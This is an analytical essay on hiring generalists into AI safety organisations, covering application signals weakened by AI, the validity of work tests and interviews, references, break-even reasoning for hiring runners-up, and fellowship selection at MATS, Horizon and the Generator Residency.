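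Cover letters used to show a candidate's interest in the job as well as their quality, and language models are changing both signals, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. This matters for AI safety employers because they look for mission alignment. Someone who spent an evening writing a letter to one organisation probably wanted to work there, but a letter that a model wrote in 30 seconds is no evidence of that.

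Some AI safety recruiters distrust applications that look too good. In interviews in 2026, they described CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be authentic. One recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. An honest candidate who fits the job perfectly may now face the same suspicion.

### Good decisions that leave little evidence

Even if employers could trust every word of an application, candidates would have trouble proving their judgement. The results of a decision come late and depend heavily on luck. If a good grantmaker's projects succeed 60% of the time and a mediocre one's succeed 40% of the time, the mediocre grantmaker still has about a 24% chance of having at least as many successes after ten grants each. If the better grantmaker's success rate is 50%, that chance is about 41%. And if each project runs for two years,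 a grantmaker with three years' experience will have only a few finished projects to show.

An employer can ask why a candidate made a decision rather than how it turned out. But once people know the result, they tend to give better reasons than they had at the time. A dated memo that predicted a project's failure and explained why would be much better evidence, but it usually belongs to a former employer and contains things the candidate can't share.

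Candidates can't show many of their good decisions because the details are confidential. A grantmaker can't publish the reasons for turning down a founder, and an official can't share the private advice they gave a minister. Other good decisions are invisible because they prevented a problem. If a programme manager turns away an applicant who would have bullied the other fellows, not even the manager will know that the decision prevented bullying.

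CVs list the posts people held but show little about the choices they made in them. Two candidates might each have run a research fellowship from 2023 to 2025. One inherited a programme for 30 people and repeated it. The other noticed that few fellows were finding jobs, cut the intake to 15 and doubled the mentoring. The second probably showed better judgement, but the first candidate's CV shows a programme twice as large. The second can explain these decisions in a cover letter, but someone who never made such decisions could write the same thing.

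Researchers have an advantage because they publish papers. A stranger can see which question they asked, how they tested it and which weaknesses they admitted, without the researchers' employer having to give permission. Papers are imperfect evidence of taste, since a supervisor may have chosen the question. Still, operations staff and grantmakers rarely have anything comparable to show, because their best work may be running payroll on time, in operations, or writing a confidential recommendation, in grantmaking.

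Aleksei Khvostov, who is moving into AI safety from media and editorial work, distinguishes generalists from "legible generalists". Khvostov thinks many people have the skill and motivation but don't know how to turn their experience into evidence an AI safety organisation can evaluate.

### Signals without a shared definition

The two researchers who had asked employers about generalists found the same problem when they later interviewed 18 professionals and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in areas such as technology, law, government and health care. Most came to the study through the response to the researchers' first article, so the sample probably includes too many people with frustrating job searches. The researchers also did not separate those who had found work in AI safety from those still looking. One of the two, Enisa Ismaili, has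 a stake in the findings because she is co-launching GenerAISts, a project to close the generalist skills gap.

Nine of the candidates didn't know which signals counted, and some people on the hiring side seemed unsure too. One person who matches candidates with employers described requests to screen for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", with no shared definition of any of them. Two screeners could therefore follow the same instructions and reach opposite conclusions about the same person.

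Five of the seven people on the hiring side described questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community. They covered which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had taken part in and how fluently they used the field's vocabulary. These accounts are stronger evidence than the candidates' complaints, because employers have little reason to make their own screening sound bad. Going to events shows some commitment, but it costs far less for someone in London or Berkeley than for an equally committed person in Nairobi, so attendance also reflects where people live.

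Three organisations said they found it hard to interpret credentials from outside the field. Candidates responded by guessing what employers wanted. One described the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence. Another, with ten years in product development, heard that building something would demonstrate agency, but found nobody who could say what kind of project would count or whom to work with. This candidate also pointed out that people self-directed enough to build things alone may not be looking for a job.

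Seven interviewees thought better feedback would be one of the biggest improvements. A rejected candidate often can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described their skills badly or applied at the wrong time, so they don't know what to change. At least one organisation has tried giving the same general feedback to everyone it rejected at a given stage, which takes far less time than writing individual feedback.

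### Marais's six months of preparation

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer and developer, describes closely following the usual advice after deciding in late 2025 to move into AI safety. Advisers at two careers organisations confirmed that the field needed such skills, although job boards seldom mentioned them. The advisers recommended volunteering and taking a course.

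Marais volunteered for two organisations. For AISafety.com, Marais researched what users needed and redesigned the events page. For IAIGA.org, the work was a complete rebrand, a new website and a database for managing signatures. Marais also took a course, went to a conference in London and treated paid work as a side project for six months. By June 2026, this had led to some promising conversations but no paid contract.

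This is one person's experience, and small organisations may rarely need a web designer for long. But Marais had finished useful work for organisations in the field, which is what employers say they want. If that isn't enough, candidates with less time to give have reason to doubt that they can do enough.

Marais doubted the advice to write publicly because it seemed a poor use of time for someone who works in operations. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed. West thought candidates should instead "clearly demonstrate success" in the kind of work they want, which usually isn't writing. But West admitted that this is especially hard for generalists. A recruiter, for example, may have no better way to show skill at recruiting than to write about it.

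Another commenter objected that the field shouldn't say it is short of generalists when it means highly skilled ones. West replied that this level of skill is hard to specify in an advertisement. Many people read "senior" as a number of years, so talented young people don't apply. Inviting anyone who can do a certain task mostly tests applicants' confidence, while inviting only those who have already done it shuts out people who could learn. Asking trusted contacts for names avoids these problems, but then West hires nobody from outside that circle.

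Another commenter argued that hiring that depends on knowing what to signal to people from another culture will favour communications specialists. They said it will filter out good engineers and project managers for lacking a skill that hardly affects their work. This argument seems right for a payroll specialist, but less so for a programme manager who has to win over mentors and funders.

### Why nobody pays to discover untested people

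An employer that tries people out instead of relying on signals pays the whole cost of the trial but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a trial takes $10,000 of staff time, one untested person in five turns out to be excellent, and each excellent person is worth an extra $80,000 to the field. The average trial then produces $16,000 of value, which is more than it costs. But once other employers hear how good a recruit is, the recruit can move elsewhere or ask for more pay. If the employer keeps only a quarter of the value, it gets back $4,000 on average for its $10,000, so it does better to wait for someone else to run the trial.

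Amanda Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this idea by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace. She gave some detailed public evaluations and others only coarse ones. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did receiving a more detailed evaluation. Because Pallais chose the workers at random, greater talent can't explain why they did better. Some had apparently been short of work because no employer had tried them.

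Any employer in that marketplace could read the evaluations. AI safety has no public ratings, and organisations usually share what they learn about someone through private references. Newcomers would benefit if organisations gave volunteers and short-term staff a specific written assessment to show others. Writing one might take an hour, and Pallais's results suggest that the detail would matter.

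Pallais also argued that employers hire too few inexperienced workers when the workers cannot compensate them. Volunteering is one way to compensate an employer, and Marais in effect did this by working on two trials without a fee.

An organisation that cares about reducing AI risk should be more willing than an ordinary company to discover people who will later work elsewhere. But many can't spare staff to supervise them, and those with plenty of good applicants have little reason to take a chance on them. One commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* noted that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants for a post can take the top candidate and pass over several others who are about as capable. Some of those people will take jobs in other fields because they need the income. Paid fellowships are one way for funders to cover the cost of finding out how good such people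 are.

### What public work reveals

Candidates who can't get a trial are usually told to publish something. The 38 AI safety leaders in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* strongly recommended it, and suggested blog posts, comments, videos and useful things built with AI. 80,000 Hours explained that employers need to know a person can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable.

Public work can show some of these qualities. Someone who finishes a project that nobody asked for probably has a bias for action. An essay shows how its author weighs evidence, and replies to critics may show more, because they reveal whether the author can admit a mistake. If other people use a tool, its maker must have found a problem worth solving.

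But AI has made essays and software easier to produce, just as it has applications, so a polished post or a working demonstration is weaker evidence than it was in 2022. Employers can learn more from things AI can't easily supply, such as a year of dated predictions or a system the candidate built that an organisation still uses six months later.

Spence noted that the same characteristic can be a useful signal for one kind of job and useless for another. An essay on AI policy is a sample of a policy researcher's work, but it is weak evidence of whether an operations manager will keep a secret, deal calmly with an angry colleague or check the accounts every month. Khvostov would like the field to list concrete examples of proof for different kinds of generalist, and suggests case studies and small field-building experiments with measurable results. An operations candidate could, for instance,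 write an induction checklist for a new organisation and report what its first three recruits still had to ask. An organiser of the Generator Residency, the programme for generalists, promised in June 2026 to publish a set of project ideas, from which candidates might at least learn what one programme values.

The advice also favours people who write easily in English and know the field's style. According to Khvostov, much AI safety material assumes familiarity with effective altruism, American and British career norms, and a particular way of reasoning in public. Some experienced people aren't free to publish. A serving official may need permission to write about AI policy, even though policy employers say they lack people with government experience.

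### Candidates without savings or spare time

A signal works only if better candidates can produce it more easily, but how easily someone can produce public work depends heavily on money and free time. A 100-hour project takes two and a half weeks for someone who can live on savings and work on it full time. A parent with a full-time job and five free hours a week needs 20 weeks. A freelancer who turns down work at $50 an hour to do it loses $5,000.

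This can reverse the result in the fellowship example. If a strong candidate has so little free time that each hour feels like three, a plan that takes five hours feels like 15 hours of work, which is more than the 12 that a place in the next round is worth. The strong candidate therefore doesn't apply, while a weak candidate with a free weekend and some help from AI does.

Most of the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and similar activities. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and one had built evaluation tools at night and at weekends without pay. Three had received a grant for changing careers or a paid fellowship. Seven felt that carrying on was no longer sustainable. One person who replied to Marais had been out of work for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking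 for an operations job at a high-impact organisation.

Applications also take a lot of time in total. The researchers gave the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one post. Of those 2,000 hours, 1,996 are spent by people who do not get the job. Even if AI produced 90% of the applications with almost no effort, the rest would still take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Several interviewees said that employers greatly underestimated how long an application would take.

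Karen Alston, who is also trying to move into the field, replied to Marais by asking whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais wondered whether some of that selection might be appropriate, since AI safety depends on a small number of donors and its jobs can be insecure. That argument is somewhat persuasive for founders, but an employer can't tell from a year of unpaid work whether a candidate is comfortable with risk or has a partner who pays the rent.

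Short paid contracts would shift some of the cost to employers. Mark Aiken, another commenter, suggested hiring outsiders to write a communications strategy, simplify a recruitment process or review standard legal agreements. The employer would get something useful even if the person did not suit a permanent job, and the candidate would be paid and have relevant work to show. Somebody would still have to define each task and check the result, which is difficult for organisations that are already short of managers. Marais was considering a service to match skilled freelancers with AI safety organisations, and thought the first step was to ask employers what stops them from using freelancers now.

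## How hiring panels test for these qualities, and how well the tests predict

Most candidates don't get a short paid contract first, so they have to prove themselves in a hiring round. A typical round starts with a quick check of every applicant and ends with days of close attention to a few.

### From the application form to the offer

*Our Hiring Process* describes a fairly standard sequence at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Staff read anonymised answers to the application questions before they look at CVs. A few weeks after the deadline, they invite some applicants to take a paid skills test lasting a couple of hours. One to three staff members then interview the best candidates, and the remaining candidates do a paid two-week work trial.

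METR's hiring process can include a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. An older METR page described a final trial of a few weeks.

Coefficient Giving usually follows its first screen with a work test instead of an interview. Its *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) explains that recruiters and the future manager design each test together, and that graders don't know whose answers they are reading. A test can take five hours, and grading a whole round can take a week. Some candidates withdraw when they see what the work involves, which Coefficient Giving considers a good result.

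Each stage can reveal some of the qualities that employers want and will probably miss others.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Context, and specific reasons for caring about the work | Whether the applicant can do the job |
| Work test | Reasoning, writing, and judgement about a problem that someone else chose | Whether the applicant would have noticed the problem unprompted |
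| Structured interview | How the applicant made past decisions and responds to a challenge | Faults that the applicant has learned to talk around |
| Work trial | Priorities, follow-through and behaviour towards colleagues | How the person works when nobody is assessing them |
| Reference | Reliability, bias for action, and judgement over months or years | Almost everything, if the referee praises everyone |

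In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against a scale they agreed beforehand. To test epistemics, for example, they might ask about a project the candidate decided to stop. A candidate would score high for naming the evidence that changed their mind and explaining why they hadn't looked for it sooner, and low for blaming a colleague. In an unstructured interview, the interviewers choose their questions as the conversation develops, so two candidates may never get the same one.

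### Screening 1,500 applicants

Suppose 1,500 people apply for a job, as many as applied in Coefficient Giving's spring round, and 30 of them are suitable. A screen that passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 5% of the rest would pass 24 suitable people and about 74 unsuitable ones, and would reject six suitable people. Only about a quarter of those who pass would be suitable, even though the screen rejects 95% of unsuitable applicants, because so many more unsuitable people applied.

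A work test with the same accuracy would leave about 23 people, 19 of them suitable. A third such stage would leave about 15, nearly all suitable, but by then the employer would have rejected half of the suitable applicants. The real result is probably worse, because different stages can make the same mistakes. If the screen and the test both favour people who write in the field's style, the test will correct few of the screen's mistakes.

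The employer could keep most of the six by loosening the screen. If it passed 95% of the suitable people and 20% of the rest, about 322 people would take the work test, including four or five more suitable ones. At half an hour each, grading the extra 225 tests would take about 112 hours, or 25 hours for each additional suitable person. That seems like little time for a foundation that expects a new grantmaker to direct $30 million in the first year. The burden on the extra applicants would be greater, because they would spend a total of 1,125 hours on the five-hour test and almost none of them would get the job.

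### What a work test adds

Mieux Donner's *From job posting to hire* gives unusually complete figures for a 2026 hiring round. Mieux Donner is a small French nonprofit that raises money for effective charities. The jobs were not in AI safety, but the process was similar to those above.

| Stage | Entered | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Written application | 424 | 189 |
| Long practical task | 163 | 27 |
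| Session working alongside the director | 27 | 9 |
| Final interview | 9 | 4 |

Mieux Donner hired three of the four finalists. Scores on the written application were almost uncorrelated with scores on the practical task. That low correlation probably understates how useful the application was, since the 235 people with the weakest applications never took the task. Task scores don't measure job performance either, and Mieux Donner has not yet reported how its recruits are doing. Still, if it had chosen finalists by their applications, it would have picked a very different group.

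Personality and problem-solving tests also influenced Mieux Donner's second-stage ranking more than intended. They carried a third of the weight and the task carried two-thirds, but candidates' test scores varied much more than their task scores. If everyone scores between six and seven on one exercise and between one and nine on another, the second will largely decide the ranking even when the weights are equal.

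Similarly, a coding test on which many people get full marks can rule out those who can't program, but it can't show which of the good programmers have research taste. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes scoring 600 out of 600 on the MATS coding test and not getting an offer, while acquaintances got in with 500 or 480.

AI has also made work tests harder to design. Coefficient Giving is trying tasks that need judgement in complicated situations, and formats that include video. Mieux Donner runs each question through the leading AI models and sets its scale so that a typical ChatGPT answer gets about five out of ten. Applicants may use AI, but they have to improve on its answers. Some questions that had worked were useless by the next check because newer models could answer them. Mieux Donner expects it to become steadily harder to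 find a task that a talented person can do in 30 minutes and AI can't.

Employers who use work tests tend to trust them. The research lead who did the hiring described in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* considered the work test and references the two most informative parts of the process, though this is one person's impression from one new team.

### What personnel psychologists have measured

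Psychologists judge a hiring method by the correlation between candidates' scores and later ratings of their work. The correlation is 0 if the scores don't help predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of studies and reported correlations above 0.5 for work samples, structured interviews and tests of general cognitive ability. Thousands of later papers cited their figures.

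Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that many of these figures were much too high. The table uses the comparison from their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). In about one setting in ten, a test's validity would be lower than the figure in the last column.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 |
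|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Most of the change comes from how researchers corrected for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, their scores are bunched together, and the test looks less useful than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among recruits is 60% of the spread among applicants, and the adjustment raises the correlation by about two-thirds.

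But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had hired without using the test. Their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so Sackett and colleagues calculated that the adjustment should generally be under 10%. Earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to these studies too.

Other psychologists dispute the new figures. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that the lower estimate for cognitive ability leads to several paradoxes. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading. One method may rank below another only because its studies had more uncorrected range restriction. Sackett's team had replied to an earlier critique in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*.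 They said they support correcting when researchers have the necessary information, but that many studies don't record how the employees got their jobs.

*Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection. It estimates that only about a quarter of the variation in performance ratings comes from the employees themselves. The rest comes from sources that no hiring test could predict, such as differences between the managers who rate them. The paper therefore proposes squaring the correlation between test scores and ratings, then multiplying the result by four. An observed correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in ratings but, by this estimate, 36% of the part a test could predict. A reply, *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, defends the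 usual measure. The 2022 estimates already allow for unreliable ratings, though they assume much less noise than Foster, Steel and colleagues do.

An AI safety employer can act before this dispute is settled, because several findings hold in both the old and new figures. Structured interviews predict better than unstructured ones, work samples are useful, and years of experience predict little. Design quality also matters a great deal, since the correlation between structured interview scores and job performance ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. Combining methods helps too. Sackett and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.61 for six methods combined and 0.56 without the cognitive test. The test therefore adds little, and it produces the largest average gap between Black and White candidates of the methods they compared.

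It is much less certain how far these results apply to judgement about AI risk, because the studies used managers' ratings of overall performance, mostly in ordinary jobs. If a manager can't tell whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe, the rating will mostly reflect what the manager can see, such as clear memos and met deadlines. A work test could predict those ratings well without identifying the people who choose the right problems.

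Small employers can't tell from their own data how well their hiring tests predict. In the comments on *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round*, someone with access to the data calculated the correlation between a cognitive test and the other parts of the process. It was 0.19 for six research candidates and 0.79 for four operations candidates. With only four people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.79 runs from about −0.7 to almost 1, which is too wide to be of much use.

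### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 means for one hire

An employer choosing between two random applicants without a test would pick the better worker half the time. Hiring the one with the higher test score would raise that to about 60% if the test's correlation with job performance were 0.3, and to about 63% if it were 0.4.

Employers usually do better than this because they hire from the top of a large group. The table shows the prospects of someone who scores higher than about 98% of applicants, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

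| Correlation | Chance of being better than the average applicant | Chance of being among the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 46% |

A structured interview with a correlation of 0.4 would thus raise the employer's chance of hiring someone from the best tenth of applicants from 10% to 30%. About one in five people with outstanding interviews would be worse than the average applicant. Even a combination of methods that reaches 0.6 would miss the best tenth slightly more than half the time. An employer who insists on exceptional people therefore has good reason to look for stronger evidence.

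### Why employers trust people who have worked with the candidate

Work tests and short trials show what people can do when they try their hardest. Sackett and colleagues call this maximum performance, as distinct from typical performance, which also depends on how much effort someone sustains over a long period. Almost anyone can be prompt and thorough for two days while a potential employer watches. A former manager knows whether the candidate still answered difficult emails eight months into the job, and what they did when a project failed.

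This helps explain why the employers interviewed by MATS Research relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a calibrated reference. They had little use for ordinary academic references because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship project was often too short to show who could work independently and who needed close supervision.

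The value of a reference depends on how often the referee would say the same about someone unsuitable. Of the 98 people who passed the screen, 24 are suitable. If a professor warmly recommends 95% of suitable people and 90% of the others, a warm letter raises the chance that a candidate is suitable from 25% to 26%. A research lead who has supervised 40 juniors might describe 60% of suitable people, but only 5% of the others, as among the best they have worked with. That praise would raise the chance from 25% to 80%.

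Those percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how well references predict performance in AI safety. A mentor who wants former fellows to find jobs may also exaggerate, and two people who know each other well may share prejudices. The employers' preference is reasonable but untested.

It also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A civil servant with 15 years' experience may have excellent references from people whose standards no AI safety employer knows. Those references look to the employer like the professor's letter, even if the referee is a harsh judge. Some employers don't advertise at all. Two people have guessed how common this is, though neither had data. A field-builder guessed that employers fill 30 to 50% of paid jobs in the movement without an open round, and a commenter put it at over 80% for senior jobs and around 20% for junior ones.

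If an employer has 30 suitable applicants but considers only the ten its contacts know, it may fill the post and conclude that its network works well, without ever learning whether any of the other 20 were better. In Mieux Donner's hiring round, candidates from a directory of people interested in high-impact work did no better than average, and none of the 51 reached the final interview. A French job board for socially useful work supplied 60 candidates and two of the four finalists. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that well-connected candidates are better at the work.

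Employers can get some sense of how generous an unfamiliar referee is by asking for comparisons. It is harder to give empty praise in answer to "How many people have you managed in this kind of job, and how many were better?" than to a request for a general opinion. Coefficient Giving tries to reach beyond its network. Two full-time staff look for applicants from a wider range of backgrounds, it sent recruiters to conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India in 2025, and it has hired several people who first submitted a general expression of interest. But it pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate, which rewards people who already know someone suitable.

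### Eight stages in eight months

When employers lack a trusted reference, they often add more hiring stages. One senior professional interviewed in 2026 went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected a less extensive process for a more senior job in another industry.

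Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what the candidate had submitted. The same person came across forms that supposedly took half an hour but contained several essay questions. Someone else pointed out that a several-day, in-person trial is hard for candidates who need a visa or time off from another job. These are individual accounts and don't show what is typical.

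A long hiring process can still lack rigour. Eight accounts from these interviews described assessors who were still learning how to judge work outside research. Some of these assessors relied heavily on questions written by AI or were early in their own careers. In one case, the work test measured different skills from those in the job description, a problem that a longer process would not fix.

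A well-run process can be much faster. Rethink Priorities' *Our Hiring Process* allows one to two weeks each for reviewing applications, for candidates to complete a paid test, for grading it and for evaluating interviews. That is four to eight weeks, plus scheduling, before the organisation asks for two or three references. Mieux Donner promised replies within one to two weeks but sometimes took nearly three, because its director was reviewing applications while running the organisation alone. Most of the candidates who withdrew had found another job. Candidates lost this way may well be better than average, since good people get other offers.

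Coefficient Giving would sometimes rather lose a candidate who can't spare the time than hire without good information. Promising candidates do sometimes fail at the last stage. At the organisation where applicants with impressive operations CVs did badly in work trials, a candidate with a less obviously relevant background excelled. That person set sensible priorities, worked thoroughly and made good decisions alone.

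The episode supports giving a work test to more people before relying on their CVs, but it does not show that impressive CVs are a bad sign. A candidate with a modest CV usually reaches the trial only by doing very well on an earlier test, while one with an impressive CV may get there with an average result. Trial candidates with modest CVs may therefore be better at the work, even if CVs are slightly useful for predicting performance across all applicants.

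### When to hire the runner-up

At the end of a hiring round, an employer may have a candidate who is probably good but falls short of the bar. Critics think Coefficient Giving should hire such people instead of leaving posts empty, and one argued that slightly weaker grantmakers could still do a great deal of good. The only reason Muehlhauser gave for keeping the bar high was that managers' time is scarce.

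Whether to hire the runner-up depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the runner-up will do the job well. Let *V* be the value of a good recruit compared with an empty post, and *C* the cost of a bad recruit compared with an empty post. Hiring the runner-up gains *V* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected gain is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is above zero when

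*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

If a bad hire would do as much harm as a good hire would do good, the employer should hire anyone with a better than even chance of doing well. If the harm would be three times as large as the good, a candidate needs a 75% chance.

If a grantmaker would direct $30 million, for example, *V* is much less than $30 million. According to Muehlhauser, a vacancy usually delays the money by a year, so the loss is the value lost through that delay.

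| Assumption | *V* | *C* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay wastes a tenth of the money's value, and a bad grantmaker wastes a third | $3 million | $10 million | 77% |
| Delay and a bad grantmaker each waste a tenth | $3 million | $3 million | 50% |
| Delay wastes half, and a bad grantmaker wastes a tenth | $15 million | $3 million | 17% |

People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years should see delay as very harmful, and so lean towards the last row and a lower hiring bar. Seven of the professionals interviewed in 2026 noticed this tension. They were surprised that the field was so cautious about hiring when it was willing to take risks in areas such as grantmaking.

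Muehlhauser's point about managers adds another term, the expected value of waiting (*W*). If a manager has time for only one more recruit, hiring the runner-up means giving up the chance to hire someone better in the next round. The employer should then hire the runner-up only if *p* > (*C* + *W*) / (*V* + *C*). In the middle row of the table, a *W* of $1 million raises the break-even chance from 50% to 67%.

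A shortage of managers can justify leaving a post empty, but only if a better candidate is likely to appear soon. Coefficient Giving routinely ends rounds with fewer hires than it planned, which suggests that waiting helps less than an employer might hope. The critics have the better argument here, at least for general grantmaking posts where several runners-up came close to being hired. Their case is weaker for posts such as head of a programme, where one person's mistakes can misdirect a whole team.

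Employers can also lower *C*. Coefficient Giving already requires a second person to approve most grants, which should catch some of a new grantmaker's worst mistakes. A probation period limits how long a bad hire stays only if the employer is willing to dismiss them, and small organisations are often reluctant to do so. An employer who offered a six-month contract with a fixed decision date would be more open about the uncertainty. Such a contract would suit a candidate who is between jobs better than one who would have to resign from a secure post.

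## How fellowships, residencies and incubators assess people

A fellowship lets employers learn much of what they would from a six-month contract, without hiring anyone. A mentor sees how the fellow chooses problems, takes criticism and finishes work, and can later give employers a calibrated reference. Sometimes the mentor works for an organisation that is hiring, so no reference is needed.

MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026). In winter 2023–24, MATS also asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could achieve. The mentors thought 77% could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a research organisation.

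Mentors rated how strongly they believed each fellow should get support to continue, and the average was 8.1 out of 10. An employer learns little from an 8 if most fellows get one. The more specific questions are more useful, because mentors thought only about one fellow in six could found an organisation.

### MATS: 2,200 applicants and 120 offers

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, or one in 18. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) describes the three stages of selection. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then graded the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Roughly 600 to 800 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted.

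MATS let 14 applicants through to mentors despite low scores on its written screen, because they were in the top tenth on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. These groups are small, but the scoring formula probably gave coding too little weight near the cut-off.

Another 23 applicants were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process. Mentors ranked five of the nine who had scored well enough to advance, and eight of the 14 who had not. The written score made no visible difference to the chances of these applicants, whom a mentor already knew. Nanda may have done much of the ranking, so this doesn't show that an independent mentor would have agreed with the rankings.

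Mentors ranked none of the 892 other applicants for experimental research who failed the second stage. But they invited only 11 of them to take a work test, so the lack of rankings isn't evidence that the screen was right about them.

MATS also tries to measure motivation. It asked applicants to rank AI risks by importance and scored how closely each ranking matched a reference order (MATS, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 2026). An applicant who cares deeply about AI risk but disagrees with that order loses points, so the exercise partly measures agreement with the programme.

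MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations were the best predictor of whether mentors would rank an applicant. A newcomer may apply to MATS because they lack such a reference, then lose the place to someone who has one. The references may well be informative, but mentors could also be choosing people their colleagues know.

MATS also has to choose the mentors who observe its fellows. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept 80. One commenter said outsiders couldn't trust the mentor selection unless MATS gave more specific criteria or named the people involved.

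Fellows who do well can stay on for an extension, which gives mentors longer to watch them. In spring 2024, 36 people stayed on, and three-quarters of them published their results in some form. Within about five months of the programme, 61% were working full time on AI safety, according to MATS.

### Policy fellowships: 30 people among 15,000

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation in London, advertised for a recruiter to help choose both staff and visiting researchers. One puzzle the recruiter would work on, according to GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* (2025), is how to find "the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications" (one in 500) without missing anyone suitable. The advertisement does not present these figures as the acceptance rate of any fellowship.

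Recruiters in the field reportedly spend between 30 seconds and five minutes on an application. At five minutes each, 15,000 applications take 1,250 hours, or about 31 weeks of full-time work. At 30 seconds each, they take just over three weeks, but the reader has time to notice little more than a degree and a job title. A fellowship can't observe applicants for months before choosing its fellows, so it has to rely on the same weak evidence that made employers want fellowships.

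The odds for a serious applicant are better than one in 500. An organiser of another selective programme estimated that 80% of its applications were speculative, and that about 20 of the 200 to 300 relevant candidates got in. If GovAI's applicant pool were similar, 3,000 serious applicants would compete for 30 places.

The Horizon fellowship places people in Washington policy offices, where supervisors can see whether a fellow meets an urgent deadline and gets on with people from the other party. Their praise should help a fellow who wants to stay in government. An AI safety nonprofit may find that praise harder to interpret, since it doesn't know how demanding those supervisors are or how many fellows they have seen.

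Horizon also helps applicants who narrowly miss a place. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares rejection letters from more than 20 programmes, reports that Horizon invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington, offers them $400 of credit for reviews of their applications and adds them to its talent lists. Most programmes just tell people to apply again. One applicant who reached the third stage at MATS received long, specific comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model.

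Placement data for policy fellowships are patchy. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for European policy jobs, reports a 70% success rate (58 of 83 alumni). Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 alumni, includes over 200 from MATS but only 11 from IAPS, so one person changing jobs could move IAPS's placement rate by nine percentage points.

### The Generator Residency

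The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation created for generalists, ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Applications closed on 27 April. The 27 residents received $6,000 a month plus housing. The organisers don't appear to have published the number of applicants. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* (2026) describes recently rejected applicants growing frustrated at a BlueDot Impact panel in May as the speakers explained how badly the field needed generalists.

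Residents spent the first few weeks writing and revising their own project pitches while they got to know people in the field. Kairos and Constellation then gave them a budget and mentors from organisations such as METR and Redwood. This tests whether residents can decide which problems are worth solving, which a work test usually can't do.

What an employer can learn from a project depends on who saw the work up close. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes Eliana Du's work as chief of staff to Nicole Ross, who leads a team at Constellation. Ross could see every week whether Du made the team more effective. Matt Handzel wrote job descriptions and built a hiring system for Jeff Alstott's new organisation, so Alstott will know whether the system worked.

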